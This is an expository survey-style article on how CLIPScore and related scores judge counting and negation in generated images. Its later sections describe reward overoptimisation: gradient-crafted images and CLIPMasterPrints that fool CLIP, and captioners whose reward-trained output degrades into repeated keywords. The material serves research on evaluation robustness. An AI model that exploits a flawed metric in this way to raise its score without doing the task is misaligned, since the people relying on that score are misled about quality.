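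Even a weak signal can separate two generators over many comparisons, though. Suppose generator A shows the right number in 60% of its images and generator B in 50%, and nothing else makes either one's images score higher. When one image from each is compared, A's scores higher with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.095, or 50.95%. If the comparisons are independent, A has about a 72% chance of winning the majority with 1,000 prompts and a 97% chance with 10,000. If the AUROC were 0.5, A would have no advantage with any number of prompts.

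By the same calculation, a bias in the score towards B's visual style could easily reverse the result. If it shifted the chances by one percentage point, B would win slightly more often, and adding prompts would make the wrong answer more certain. TIA2 can't be used to detect such a bias because all its images come from one generator.

Some of the signal may also be unrelated to counting. The annotators were told to mark an image bad if its quality was poor enough to affect the match, so a score could agree better with their labels by detecting badly drawn animals, even if it didn't respond to the number of animals.

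### Small and large numbers

Averaging the results that Kim and colleagues give for individual prompts shows how performance changes with the number requested:

| AUROC by number | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| TextNorm | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

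CLIP does best with two objects. PickScore's large advantage almost disappears at five and six, so a user who tests it only on small numbers would overestimate it. *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (2024) found a similar pattern in CLIP's text embeddings, which differ more between small quantities than between large ones. A plausible cause is that few captions contain large numbers.

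Results for single prompts vary widely. CLIP's AUROC was below 0.5 on 37 of the 146 counting prompts, and only 0.20 on the prompt for six deer. Some of this variation is chance. With 20 correct and 30 incorrect images, even a score unrelated to correctness would often have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58.

### Why two objects are easier than a number

An image that fails the prompt "a deer and an orange" is often missing one of the two, and CLIP is good at detecting which objects are present, as its results on replaced objects in SugarCrepe showed. But when the prompt is "six deer", a failed image usually still contains deer, so CLIPScore has to respond to a difference in quantity, which CLIP's training rarely rewarded it for detecting.

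In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, CLIP gave an image made from "a deer and an orange" a score of 0.385 with the full prompt. Removing the orange from the text lowered the score by 0.071, while asking for two oranges lowered it by only 0.017. This is a single image, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Some pairs of objects are harder for CLIP than others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.44 for an umbrella and a vase to 1.00 for an airplane and a fork. For "a book and a teddy bear", CLIP gave a score of 0.352 to an image that people had marked bad and 0.324 to a good one.

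### Other generators and models

The TIA2 figures for CLIP describe one small model and one generator from 2022. A larger CLIP model might do better, and a newer generator might make mistakes that are harder to detect.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* tests the metrics on different images, though these also come from older generators. On prompts about number, CLIP's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.22, its lowest in eight categories. PickScore reached 0.34, ImageReward 0.48 and TIFA 0.53. CLIP's signal is again weak. ImageReward is ahead of PickScore here but behind it on TIA2, so these results don't establish which preference model is better for counting.

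Image generators still miscount in 2026. *NumBench* (2026) tests them on 1,600 object categories and numbers from 1 to 100, and notes that most research on exact counts now relies on an object detector.

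## Negated prompts

When a prompt excludes something, as in "a cup with no spoon", the word "spoon" can raise the score of an image that shows one. CLIP ranked correct images above incorrect ones slightly more often than not on counting prompts, but with negation its ranking can be close to the reverse of the right one.

### Why "no spoon" can favour a spoon

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for cups and one for spoons. An image of a cup alone is (1, 0), and an image of a cup with a spoon is (1, 1). A suitable vector for "a cup with no spoon" would be (1, -0.5), whose cosine similarity is 0.89 with the cup alone and 0.32 with the cup and spoon. But if the text encoder encodes "no spoon" as a weak mention of a spoon, the vector might be (1, 0.5). Its cosine similarity is still 0.89 with the cup alone, but 0.95 with the cup and spoon, so the wrong image scores higher.

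Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/32 to rank COCO photographs for "a X" and for "no X", where X is a kind of object. The two rankings were nearly the same (rank correlation 0.94). For "no X", a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11.2% of the time (AUROC 0.112). Scoring photographs against the object's name alone and reversing the ranking gave an AUROC of 0.887. CLIP could therefore detect the object, but adding "no" to the prompt did not reverse the ranking.

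The word "no" does affect the text embedding. Alshehri and colleagues isolated the part of the "no X" embedding that the embedding of "a X" does not account for. Ranking photographs by this remainder alone was right 68% of the time, but in the full score the match with the object's name outweighs it. CLIP therefore has some of the information it needs for a single negation, whatever the geometric argument of Kang and colleagues implies about ideal embeddings. For "neither A nor B", the remainder itself favoured the wrong images, and ranking by it was right only 17% of the time.

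### Choosing between captions

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, introduced NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples covering photographs, videos, chest X-rays and generated images. One task is to find the image that matches a caption containing a negation, and the other is to choose the right caption for an image from four options. If a photograph shows a person but no fork, the right caption might include the person and negate the fork, while the wrong ones include the fork, negate the person, or do both. The absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the visible ones.

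ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for 39% of the COCO questions, compared with 25% for guessing. An appendix to the paper lists 16.27% for the same model without explaining the difference, but two later papers also measured 39.3%. One of them, *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026), separates the questions by the kind of caption that is correct.

| The correct caption | COCO | VOC2007 |
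|---|---|---|
| Only affirms objects | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Affirms one object and denies another | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Only denies an object | 6.8% | 3.3% |

The last row is far below chance because the wrong choices often negate an object that is visible. For the photograph of the person, a score that responds mostly to the objects named will pick "there is no person" over "there is no fork", because only the false caption names something in the picture. Larger CLIP models and newer dual encoders did no better in the tests of Alhamoud and colleagues, and Pokhrel and colleagues measured 25.1% for a large SigLIP 2 model on COCO.

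Negation lowers accuracy less in the search task. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a negated mention of an absent object to COCO captions, CLIP put the right photograph in its top five for 48.0% of them, down from 54.8% for the original captions. A model can often find the photograph from the rest of the caption while ignoring the negation. Search results are also hard to interpret because these benchmarks count an image as wrong if it satisfies the query but isn't the labelled answer, as *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes.

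### Training on synthetic negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues also tried to supply the negations that web captions lack. For about 10 million web images, a language model suggested plausible objects that the caption didn't mention, an object detector checked that they were absent, and the language model wrote captions that mentioned their absence. The team fine-tuned CLIP on these captions with the ordinary contrastive loss. In another version, they also trained the model to pick the right caption from four.

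| Fine-tuning data for CLIP | COCO questions | Negated COCO search, top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| Original web captions | 34.7% | 54.5% |
| Negated captions | 47.3% | 57.8% |
| Negated captions and four-way choices | 54.4% | 51.9% |

The original captions alone produced 6.5 of the 9.8 points gained on the search task, so most of that gain probably has little to do with negation. Those captions alone lowered accuracy on the questions, so the improvement there is better evidence that the negated captions helped. The same data raised NegCLIP from 28.6% to 56.2%. However, the four-way exercise closely resembles the test, and a model could get better at it without learning to rank images.

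Pokhrel and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and rewrite the caption. Their method removes the negated phrase and scores what remains. It also scores the denied object separately and counts that score against the caption. Accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.3% to 70.3%, or to 78.7% when the method could also use the competing captions. The 70.3% figure is more relevant to generated images, because a prompt normally comes without competing captions. The method suits "no spoon" better than "a non-red cup", since a high score for "red" might come from a red table.

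### NegT2IBench

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human labels of generated images. Its 4,800 prompts cover colour, material, direction, distance, relative size and depth. Each prompt contains up to two positive statements, such as "a red cup", and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup". This allows eight combinations, with 100 prompts for each combination in each category.

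Within a category, prompts with the same number of statements also name the same number of objects. A comparison between one positive and one negated statement therefore doesn't confuse negation with the difficulty of drawing more things. The design also addresses two ways in which an image could satisfy a negated prompt too easily:

- **Accidental success.** Cups rarely fly, so a generator could satisfy "a cup that is not flying" while ignoring the "not". A language model therefore selected attributes and relations that the objects could plausibly have.
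- **Leaving out the object.** An empty room contains no wooden bench, but it doesn't satisfy "a non-wooden bench". An image is correct only if every object in the prompt appears.

An image can still satisfy a negated prompt by accident. For example, any ordinary orange satisfies one of the prompts, "a non-brown orange". Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that negated statements are easier to satisfy by chance. They suggest adding control prompts that leave out the attribute or relation, to show how often images pass without any instruction to avoid it.

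For the human comparison, 36 people labelled 600 images, with three people per image. They answered one positively worded question about each object and each statement, such as whether the bench was wooden. The majority decided each answer, and an image's human score was the share of requirements it met. A wooden bench generated for "a non-wooden bench" would score 0.5, because the bench is there but its material is wrong.

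The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, between each score and the human score. The last two columns cover 90 images each. NegationCLIP is a version of CLIP with extra training on negation, and the detector pipeline is the benchmark's own scoring method.

| Score | All 600 images | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 13.1 | 38.5 | -1.3 |
| NegationCLIP | 16.6 | 29.4 | 2.9 |
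| ImageReward | 18.6 | 20.5 | -11.1 |
| HPSv2 | 22.3 | 38.3 | 20.7 |
| PickScore | 27.7 | 49.1 | -1.9 |
| Detector pipeline | 65.1 | 62.3 | 88.6 |
| One person against the other two | 71.1 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

BLIPScore, which computes similarity with another image-text model, had a tau of 12.4 overall and -22.2 with one negated statement. The six similarity and preference scores had tau values from 20.5 to 49.1 with one positive statement, and from -22.2 to 20.7 with one negated statement.

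A negative tau means the score disagrees with people on the order of more image pairs than it agrees on. With no ties, a value of -22.2 would mean the score reversed 61% of pairs. Choosing the image with the higher score would then be worse than choosing at random.

These values are imprecise, because the 95% intervals for groups of this size typically extend about 16 points on either side. CLIPScore's -1.3 is compatible with weak agreement or weak disagreement. Its 40-point fall between the two kinds of prompt is probably not due to chance, but HPSv2's 18-point fall could be. The intervals are narrower for all 600 images, at 7.2 to 19.1 for CLIPScore and 22.0 to 33.2 for PickScore.

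The similarity and preference scores do better on longer prompts, even when these contain negations. CLIPScore's tau was 29.7 on prompts with two positive and two negated statements. It may have reached this without handling the negations, because such prompts name more objects, so more images are likely to lack one, and CLIP is good at detecting missing objects.

Each tau also compares images from different prompts, and some prompts may get higher CLIPScores than others regardless of the image. The human scores have a similar problem. An image that breaks the prompt's only statement scores 0.5 if the prompt has one object, but 0.67 if it has two objects and their relation. A low tau may partly reflect these differences. The "no X" test of Alshehri and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares photographs for the same text, and it showed an even clearer reversal.

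### How the detector pipeline avoids the problem

The benchmark first uses an object detector to find each object that the prompt names. For relations, it then measures the objects' positions, sizes and estimated depth. For colour and material, it uses SigLIP 2, a dual encoder like CLIP, but gives it a crop of a single object with the background greyed out. SigLIP 2 compares the crop with each possible colour or material.

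Suppose the similarities for a cup, multiplied by 100, are 12.0 for red, 11.7 for orange and 9.0 for blue. The pipeline accepts every colour within 0.5 of the highest value, so this cup counts as both red and orange. It satisfies "a red cup" and "a non-blue cup" but fails "a non-red cup" and "a non-orange cup".

The crop contains only one object, so SigLIP 2 doesn't have to bind colours to objects. It doesn't have to handle negation either, because it receives only positive descriptions and a simple rule in the program reverses the result. The pipeline's success therefore shows that a dual encoder can recognise the colour of an isolated cup, but not that it can score the whole prompt "a non-red cup and a blue plate".

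The tau of 65.1 is probably a little too high, because Elfatairy and colleagues fitted the pipeline's thresholds on 140 of the 600 labelled images and kept those images in the main comparison. On the 140, the new thresholds for relations raised agreement with people from 81.3% to 88.5%. That is a difference of about ten images, too few to explain the gap between 65.1 and PickScore's 27.7.

The pipeline also passes a "not in front of" statement when the two objects seem to be at the same depth, because it finds neither in front. Such ties accounted for 55.5% of the passes on negated depth statements. These passes may often be correct, but a tie is weaker evidence than finding that the object is behind.

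People also find negated statements harder to judge. All three annotators agreed on 88.3% of positive statements but only 70.2% of negated ones. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 73.0 to 60.2. But individual annotators still matched the others closely on images for prompts with one negated statement, with a tau of 88.1, so unclear labels can't explain CLIPScore's failure on those prompts.

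NegT2IBench negates only attributes and relations, always in the form "non-red" or "is not left of". It never negates whole objects, so it has no prompts like "a cup with no spoon". All its prompts are in English.

### Asking judges in negated form

Elfatairy and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models as judges, using two versions of each question about a negated statement. For "a non-wooden bench", they asked either whether the bench was wooden, where the right answer is no, or whether it was non-wooden, where the right answer is yes. The other questions stayed the same.

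Every judge agreed less with people when the question contained the negation, with kappa falling by 1.3 to 18.8 points. The kappa of the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 74.3 to 66.5. Model size did little to prevent the drop, since the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost 16.9 points. A judge that handled the negation correctly would always change its answer between the two versions, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the statements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%.

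Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, found the same weakness when they tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions about images. The models did much worse on negated questions than on the original ones. Accuracy first fell as models grew larger and then rose, so a somewhat larger model isn't necessarily a safer judge. It is more reliable to ask the model whether the forbidden thing is present and reverse the answer in code.

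### NegationCLIP

In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NegationCLIP to correct the problem inside the text encoder. They found negation words in only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train public versions of CLIP. Even in those captions, the negation often didn't describe the picture. In one recipe caption, for example, it was part of a promise that the reader would "NOT fail with this technique".

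Park and colleagues made 229,000 new image-caption pairs in two ways. For 147,000 of them, a language model suggested an object that would suit the scene, a vision-language model checked that it was absent, and the language model added its absence to the caption. The other 82,000 came from questions about images where the answer was "no", which also provided negated actions and attributes. They then fine-tuned the text encoder with the ordinary contrastive loss and left the image encoder unchanged.

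NegRefCOCOg has 440 negated descriptions, each with two regions of the same photograph to choose from, so guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning on captions with added negations raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 57.7% to 64.1%. Fine-tuning on the original captions of the same images raised it to 60.5%, so part of the gain did not depend on the new negations. On a test of choosing between captions that affirm or deny an object, fine-tuning with the added negations raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2%.

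On NegT2IBench, NegationCLIP's overall tau is only 3.5 points above CLIPScore's, and the intervals overlap. One possible reason, which also applies to attribute binding and counting, is that a batch with the caption "a street with no cars" rarely also contains "a street with cars", so the contrastive loss does little to teach the model what "no" means.

The score also still tends to rise when an image shows something the text names, even if the text negates it. In the "no X" test of Alshehri and colleagues, NegationCLIP raised the AUROC from 0.112 to 0.190, so photographs that contained the forbidden object still usually scored higher than those without it. The CLIP model trained on NegBench's captions and four-way choices reached only 0.127, although it had become much better at choosing captions. Much of NegT2IBench depends on relations between objects, which CLIP handles poorly even without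 negation.

Park and colleagues also put the new text encoder into the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of images that matched a negated prompt rose from 29.5% to 44.9%, as measured with the question-answering model mPLUG. NegT2IBench found almost no change with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 14.5% to 14.9% of images correct, though the two versions used different guidance weights. mPLUG was the weakest of the eight judges in that benchmark, so the larger gain is less certain.

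### Comparing generators on negated prompts

Image generators often draw what a prompt excludes. Elfatairy and colleagues used their pipeline to test 11 generator set-ups, and nine were less accurate with one negated statement than with one positive statement. FLUX.2-dev was the most accurate with a positive statement, at 76.3%, but fell to 42.6% with a negated one. Janus-Pro-7B was the most accurate with a negated statement, at 54.8%. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed what the prompt had excluded.

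An average CLIPScore could rank generators wrongly on negated prompts, because showing the forbidden thing may raise the score, as may have happened with the video generators in *NEGATE*. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) describes a related risk, that a generator gets no credit for correctly leaving out the forbidden thing if the score rates images with and without it alike. The paper's three automatic checks, including CLIP, all have this weakness to some degree, and combining them reduces it but doesn't remove it.

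## Guiding images and training captioners towards a higher score

The tests so far used CLIPScore to grade existing images and captions. A program can also use it as a reward, changing an image or caption to increase the score. Some changes may increase the score without improving the match between the image and caption. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, means increasing a score so far that the quality it stands for gets worse.

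### How the score can steer an image

CLIP's image encoder is a long chain of smooth calculations, so a computer can work out how a slight change in any pixel would affect the cosine. The gradient lists these effects. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values (red, green and blue for each pixel), and the gradient has one entry for each. To raise the score, a program moves every colour value slightly in the direction its entry indicates, computes a new gradient and repeats.

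These changes can be too small to see. Suppose changing one colour value by one level, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, raises the cosine by a millionth. If the effects add up, changing every value by one level in the right direction raises it by about 0.15, half the cosine of a typical good match.

*FuseDream* (2021), a paper on generating images with CLIP, reports that a simple gradient method turned an ordinary photograph into an almost identical picture with a much higher CLIP score. Optimising a generated image could fail in the same way, with the score rising while the image stayed close to its starting point. *FuseDream* therefore replaces the plain score with a modified version, AugCLIP.

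*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) tested pictures that an editing program had changed to fit a text. After gradient-based adjustments of at most two levels per colour value, the unedited originals and images of noise outscored the successful edits. Mixing random noise into a successful edit, which requires no gradient, also raised its CLIP score until noise made up about half of the blend.

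### CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance

OpenAI's *GLIDE* compared two ways of making an image generator follow its prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the generator proposes an average, μ, for the next image and a spread, Σ, around it. CLIP guidance shifts the average in the direction that raises the match with the caption:

$$\hat{\mu}(x_t|c)=\mu(x_t|c)+s\,\Sigma(x_t|c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

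Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image, *c* is the caption, *f* and *g* are CLIP's two encoders, *s* is the guidance weight, and ∇ is the gradient. The public CLIP models had not been trained on noisy, half-finished images, so the team trained new ones on such images. Earlier programs that used a public model needed several extra tricks to produce recognisable pictures.

Classifier-free guidance doesn't use CLIP. The generator predicts the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with the caption and once with an empty text (∅), and then exaggerates the difference:

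$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t|c)=\epsilon(x_t|\emptyset)+s\left[\epsilon(x_t|c)-\epsilon(x_t|\emptyset)\right]$$

If the generator predicts 0.20 for a pixel without the caption and 0.26 with it, a guidance weight of 3 triples the difference, giving 0.20 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.38. To prepare the generator for this, the team fine-tuned it with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text.

In the team's plots of CLIP score against FID for COCO captions, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance. The paper shows these results only as curves. But when the team plotted FID against Inception Score, classifier-free guidance was better almost throughout.

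The team then showed people pairs of images and asked which matched the caption better or which looked more like a photograph, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. Each method used the guidance weight that had done best in earlier human comparisons. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, a type of score from chess. A larger gap between two methods' ratings means the higher-rated one is more likely to win a comparison.

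| Method | Match with caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | -73.2 |
| No guidance | -106.2 | -88.6 |

People ranked classifier-free guidance above CLIP guidance, the opposite of their order by CLIP score. By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 62% of the time on matching the caption and 71% on photorealism. CLIP guidance still helped, since it would beat no guidance 69% of the time on matching the caption.

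The team's explanation is that CLIP guidance finds adversarial examples, images with features that make a network give the wrong output. The human ratings fit this explanation but don't show which features of the images raised the score. The comparison is also slightly inexact because the curves are for images of 64 by 64 pixels, while people saw images of 256 by 256.

A large CLIP model trained on noisy images guided the image generation, and a different CLIP model, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, graded the results. If the team's explanation is right, guidance exploited errors in the first model that carried over to the second. This may be partly because about half of the first model's training data came from the data used for the original CLIP. Grading with a different CLIP model is therefore weak protection against overoptimisation.

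### A higher score without the sunglasses

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for editing an existing image. It trains a small network for each edit to raise a chosen reward while keeping the result close to the original. In one example, the request was to add sunglasses and the reward was CLIPScore, given here as a plain cosine. The score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared.

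Zhou and colleagues also tried a method they call the Editing Term. It adds noise to the current image and uses the generator Stable Diffusion 3 to make two predictions, one based on a description of the original and one on a description of the desired result. The difference between the predictions indicates how to change the image, much as in classifier-free guidance. The method added visible sunglasses, but the score was only 0.271.

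The edit with sunglasses gained 0.048 over the original, while the edit without them gained 0.133. A program that follows only the score would therefore choose the failed edit. This single illustrated case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

The average results are less clear. Zhou and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward for 300 edits of faces and compared their method with six others. Their method had the highest average CLIPScore, 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the runner-up. It also had the highest ImageReward, which it had not optimised, so some of the gain in CLIPScore may have been real. But it came sixth of seven on HPSv2. The Editing Term isn't reliable in every setting either. In a test on a picture of a puppy, some noise levels produced small blemishes instead of sunglasses.

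### One image that matches many texts

The sunglasses edit had to stay close to its original. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched more freely, looking for a single image that would score highly for many unrelated texts at once. For a list of captions *C*, the search tries to maximise the lowest of the image's cosines:

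$$\max_x\,\min_{c\in C}\,\cos(x,c)$$

Using the lowest cosine prevents the search from doing very well on a few captions and badly on the rest. The first target was a list of ten famous paintings, each described by its title and artist. Freiberger and colleagues tried three kinds of search:

- **From random noise.** The program followed the gradient for 1,000 steps and could change the pixels freely.
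- **From an existing picture.** The program followed the gradient but could change each colour value by at most 15 levels.
- **Without the gradient.** The program proposed images, read only their scores and proposed new ones based on the best. The images came from the decoder of Stable Diffusion, the part that turns a compressed code into a picture.

| Image | Cosine with the titles |
|---|---|
| Real painting, own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
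| Real painting, another painting's title | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Search from random noise | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Search from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Search without the gradient | 0.32 to 0.38 |

CLIP matched every real painting to its own title. But the image from the first search, which people cannot recognise as anything, scored far higher than the *Mona Lisa* on the title "Mona Lisa", and also far higher than each of the nine other paintings on its own title. If it were a candidate in image ranking, it would come first for all ten titles. In caption choice, its scores for the ten titles would be too close together to pick one out usefully.

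In a second experiment, the texts were 25 object categories from ImageNet. The image found from random noise scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs of those objects. It also beat an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 categories, which the search had not targeted. Freiberger and colleagues suggest this is because many categories are related, such as different breeds of dog. They found that BLIP and SigLIP were vulnerable too.

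They attribute this to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings. Even a good photograph usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its caption, which leaves a wide range of higher values that normal images don't reach but unusual ones may. To test this, the team moved the image and text embeddings closer together, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The fooling images they had already found then beat only 1.3% to 3.2% of the photographs, but new searches against the adjusted model found images that beat 39% to 63% of them.

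An unrestricted search for the highest CLIPScore is therefore not a way to make faithful pictures. A very high score may even be a warning sign, because real photographs rarely score that high. An image generator restricts the search by favouring realistic pictures, but the restriction has to be strong enough. The search that used Stable Diffusion's decoder still fooled CLIP, though it left out the step-by-step removal of noise that normally makes the pictures realistic. Smaller changes were safer in this experiment, since the second search fooled CLIP poorly when limited to changes of 10 levels. But that search tried to fool CLIP on many texts at once, and the earlier tests showed that changes of two levels can be enough for one text.

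### Training captioners with CLIPScore

The same problem arises when the image stays fixed and a program changes the text. Hessel and colleagues suggested in 2021 that CLIPScore might serve as a reward for training programs to write literal captions. The idea was attractive because it could make captions more detailed. Captioners usually learn to imitate human captions, which often mention only the most obvious objects. A caption that also mentions wet ground or a blue sign should match the image better.

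Cho, Yoon and colleagues tried this on COCO in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022). Their captioner learned to imitate human captions for 15 passes through the data, then trained on a reward for 25 more. Words are separate choices, so a caption can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. They therefore used reinforcement learning, which makes captions with high rewards more probable.

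For each image, the captioner writes one caption by always taking the most probable next word. It writes another with beam search, which extends several partial captions at once and chooses the most probable at the end. Suppose the beam-search caption has a CLIPScore of 0.80 and the other has 0.76. Training then makes the beam-search caption more probable, in proportion to the difference of 0.04. If the beam-search caption had scored lower than the other, training would have made it less probable.

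The next table compares five versions of the captioner. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions. The retrieval column shows how often CLIP, given the caption, ranked the right image first. The last three columns show the average percentage of words in human descriptions of the background, objects and relations that also appeared in the caption. These descriptions come from FineCapEval, a new dataset in which five people described each of 1,000 images.

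| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Retrieval | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

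With CLIPScore as the only reward, the captions contained more of the words that people used, especially for the background, but they were often barely readable. One described a "black black dog with macaroni and macaroni plate with pasta and pasta" and ended with "position position". According to the human captions, the plate held broccoli. Other captions ended in strings such as "motion stance ear stance", and one mentioned a companion for an elephant that was alone in the image.

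Some of the measurements can't detect this damage. The retrieval test uses CLIP, so it may repeat the reward's errors. The garbled captions scored better on it than human ones, which retrieved the right image only 29.5% of the time. The word counts don't penalise repeated or irrelevant words. The published code also matches strings of letters rather than whole words, so it would find "car" in a caption that mentioned only a "carpet". CIDEr does show the damage, falling from 110.3 to 11.2, but it also penalises correct details that the human captions left out.

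### Adding a reward for grammar

To repair the sentences, Cho and colleagues added a small network that estimates from CLIP's text embedding whether a caption is grammatical. They trained it to distinguish human captions from copies in which a program had repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words. They trained CLIP's text encoder along with it, so that the embedding would contain the necessary information, and left the image encoder unchanged. The new reward is twice the CLIPScore plus the estimated probability, *g*, that the caption is grammatical:

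$$R=2\times\text{CLIPScore}+g$$

A garbled caption with a CLIPScore of 0.86 and a *g* of 0 would earn 1.72, while a grammatical one with a CLIPScore of 0.79 and a *g* of 1 would earn 2.58. The grammatical caption earns more despite its lower CLIPScore because repeating keywords adds less to the total than bad grammar takes away.

The captioner trained on this reward wrote a readable sentence about a black dog beside a plate of food on a wooden floor. It kept most of the gain in detail, and CIDEr recovered to 71.0. The new reward checked grammar, but some mistakes of meaning remained. One caption described a person as "walking on a bike", and another described a single zebra as "standing together".

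In the human evaluation, ten people compared captions for 50 images on each of five criteria. Overall, they preferred the version with the grammar reward to the CIDEr version by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties. Its lead over plain imitation was smaller, at 49.0% to 41.8%. That is a difference of 36 votes out of 500, all about the same 50 images, so it could be due to chance. On relations between objects, these two versions were almost level (44.6% to 44.2%). The study did not include the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone, so it doesn't show that people prefer captions with the highest scores.

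Later work found the same weakness and tried other remedies. In *L-CLIPScore* (2025), captioners trained on a smaller CLIP-based score also repeated visual keywords and dropped articles and prepositions. Adding CIDEr to the reward corrected this but made human reference captions necessary again. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) builds fluency into the reward model itself. *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024) changes the training method, and people preferred its captions to the grammar-reward captioner's in more than 55% of comparisons.

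### ESPER's language rewards

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) took more precautions from the start in *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, ESPER, uses GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that already writes fluent English, and leaves its weights unchanged. They train only a small network, which converts CLIP's image embedding into ten vectors that GPT-2 processes as the beginning of a text. The main reward is 50 times the cosine minus 10, so a cosine of 0.20 earns 0 and a cosine of 0.22 earns 1.

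Yu and colleagues warned that incoherent texts might still earn high rewards, and added three terms to prevent this. The first penalises text for becoming much more probable under the trained system than under the original GPT-2. The second penalises words that are very improbable under a language model with no access to the image. In a text of 20 tokens, this penalty begins when a token's probability falls below about 3%. The third counts repeated words and phrases, to which language models may assign high probability.

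"Pasta and pasta" would probably incur some of these penalties. Cho and colleagues judged grammar from CLIP's text embedding, whereas ESPER's checks come from a separate model trained on ordinary text. Trained without paired images and captions, the basic version of ESPER reached a CIDEr of 29.1 on COCO, compared with 11.2 for the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone. The systems differ in other ways, so the extra rewards may explain only part of the gap.

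People who rated texts for 100 images found ESPER's more relevant and informative than those of an earlier method that used CLIP to guide GPT-2 as it generated text. But in some styles, ESPER wrote that it was raining when the picture showed a man holding an umbrella under a clear sky. Umbrellas and rain often appear together in ordinary language, so checking how probable the text is would not catch this mistake.

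### Why a useful grader can be a poor target

A score can agree well with human judgments on a benchmark and still fail as a reward, because the benchmark contains few of the cases that the score gets badly wrong. Suppose one caption in 100,000 is nonsense but gets a very high score. A benchmark of 5,000 captions has a 95% chance of containing no such captions. A training run that scores five million captions would include about 50, and each one would lead the training to make similar captions more probable.

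Ahmadi and Agrawal's experiments showed that naming more objects could raise CLIPScore even when the words were in a nonsensical order. This matters little when people write the captions, but a captioner trained on the score can learn to list objects this way. Guiding an image towards a higher score may similarly add fine pixel patterns that no photographer would produce. Picking the best of several finished images limits the search to those images, while fine-tuning a generator on the score can change everything it produces.

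Preference models have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues used their method to optimise ImageReward at different reward strengths. At the highest strength, ImageReward ended only slightly higher than at moderate strengths, while HPSv2, CLIPScore and a measure of visual appeal all got worse as optimisation continued. The scores were averaged over only three images. CLIPScore was useful as one of the warning signs because the method was not optimising it.

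## Selecting images and fine-tuning generators by the score

In best-of-n selection, a program generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In fine-tuning, it changes the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. The published results on these two uses seem to conflict. When Kim and colleagues optimised CLIP and similar scores too far, the images lost objects, showed wrong counts and looked less real. In 2025, three teams trained generators with CLIP as the reward, and the generators got better at attribute binding. Counting also improved in the two studies that reported it.

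### Choosing the best of n images

Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pools of 16, 64 and 256 images for each of 90 prompts from their TIA2 benchmark. They then selected images from the pools with CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward, PickScore and TextNorm. Their evidence includes example pictures in which the images with the top BLIP-2 scores got worse as the pools grew. In one example, the images chosen with CLIP became "arguably less realistic".

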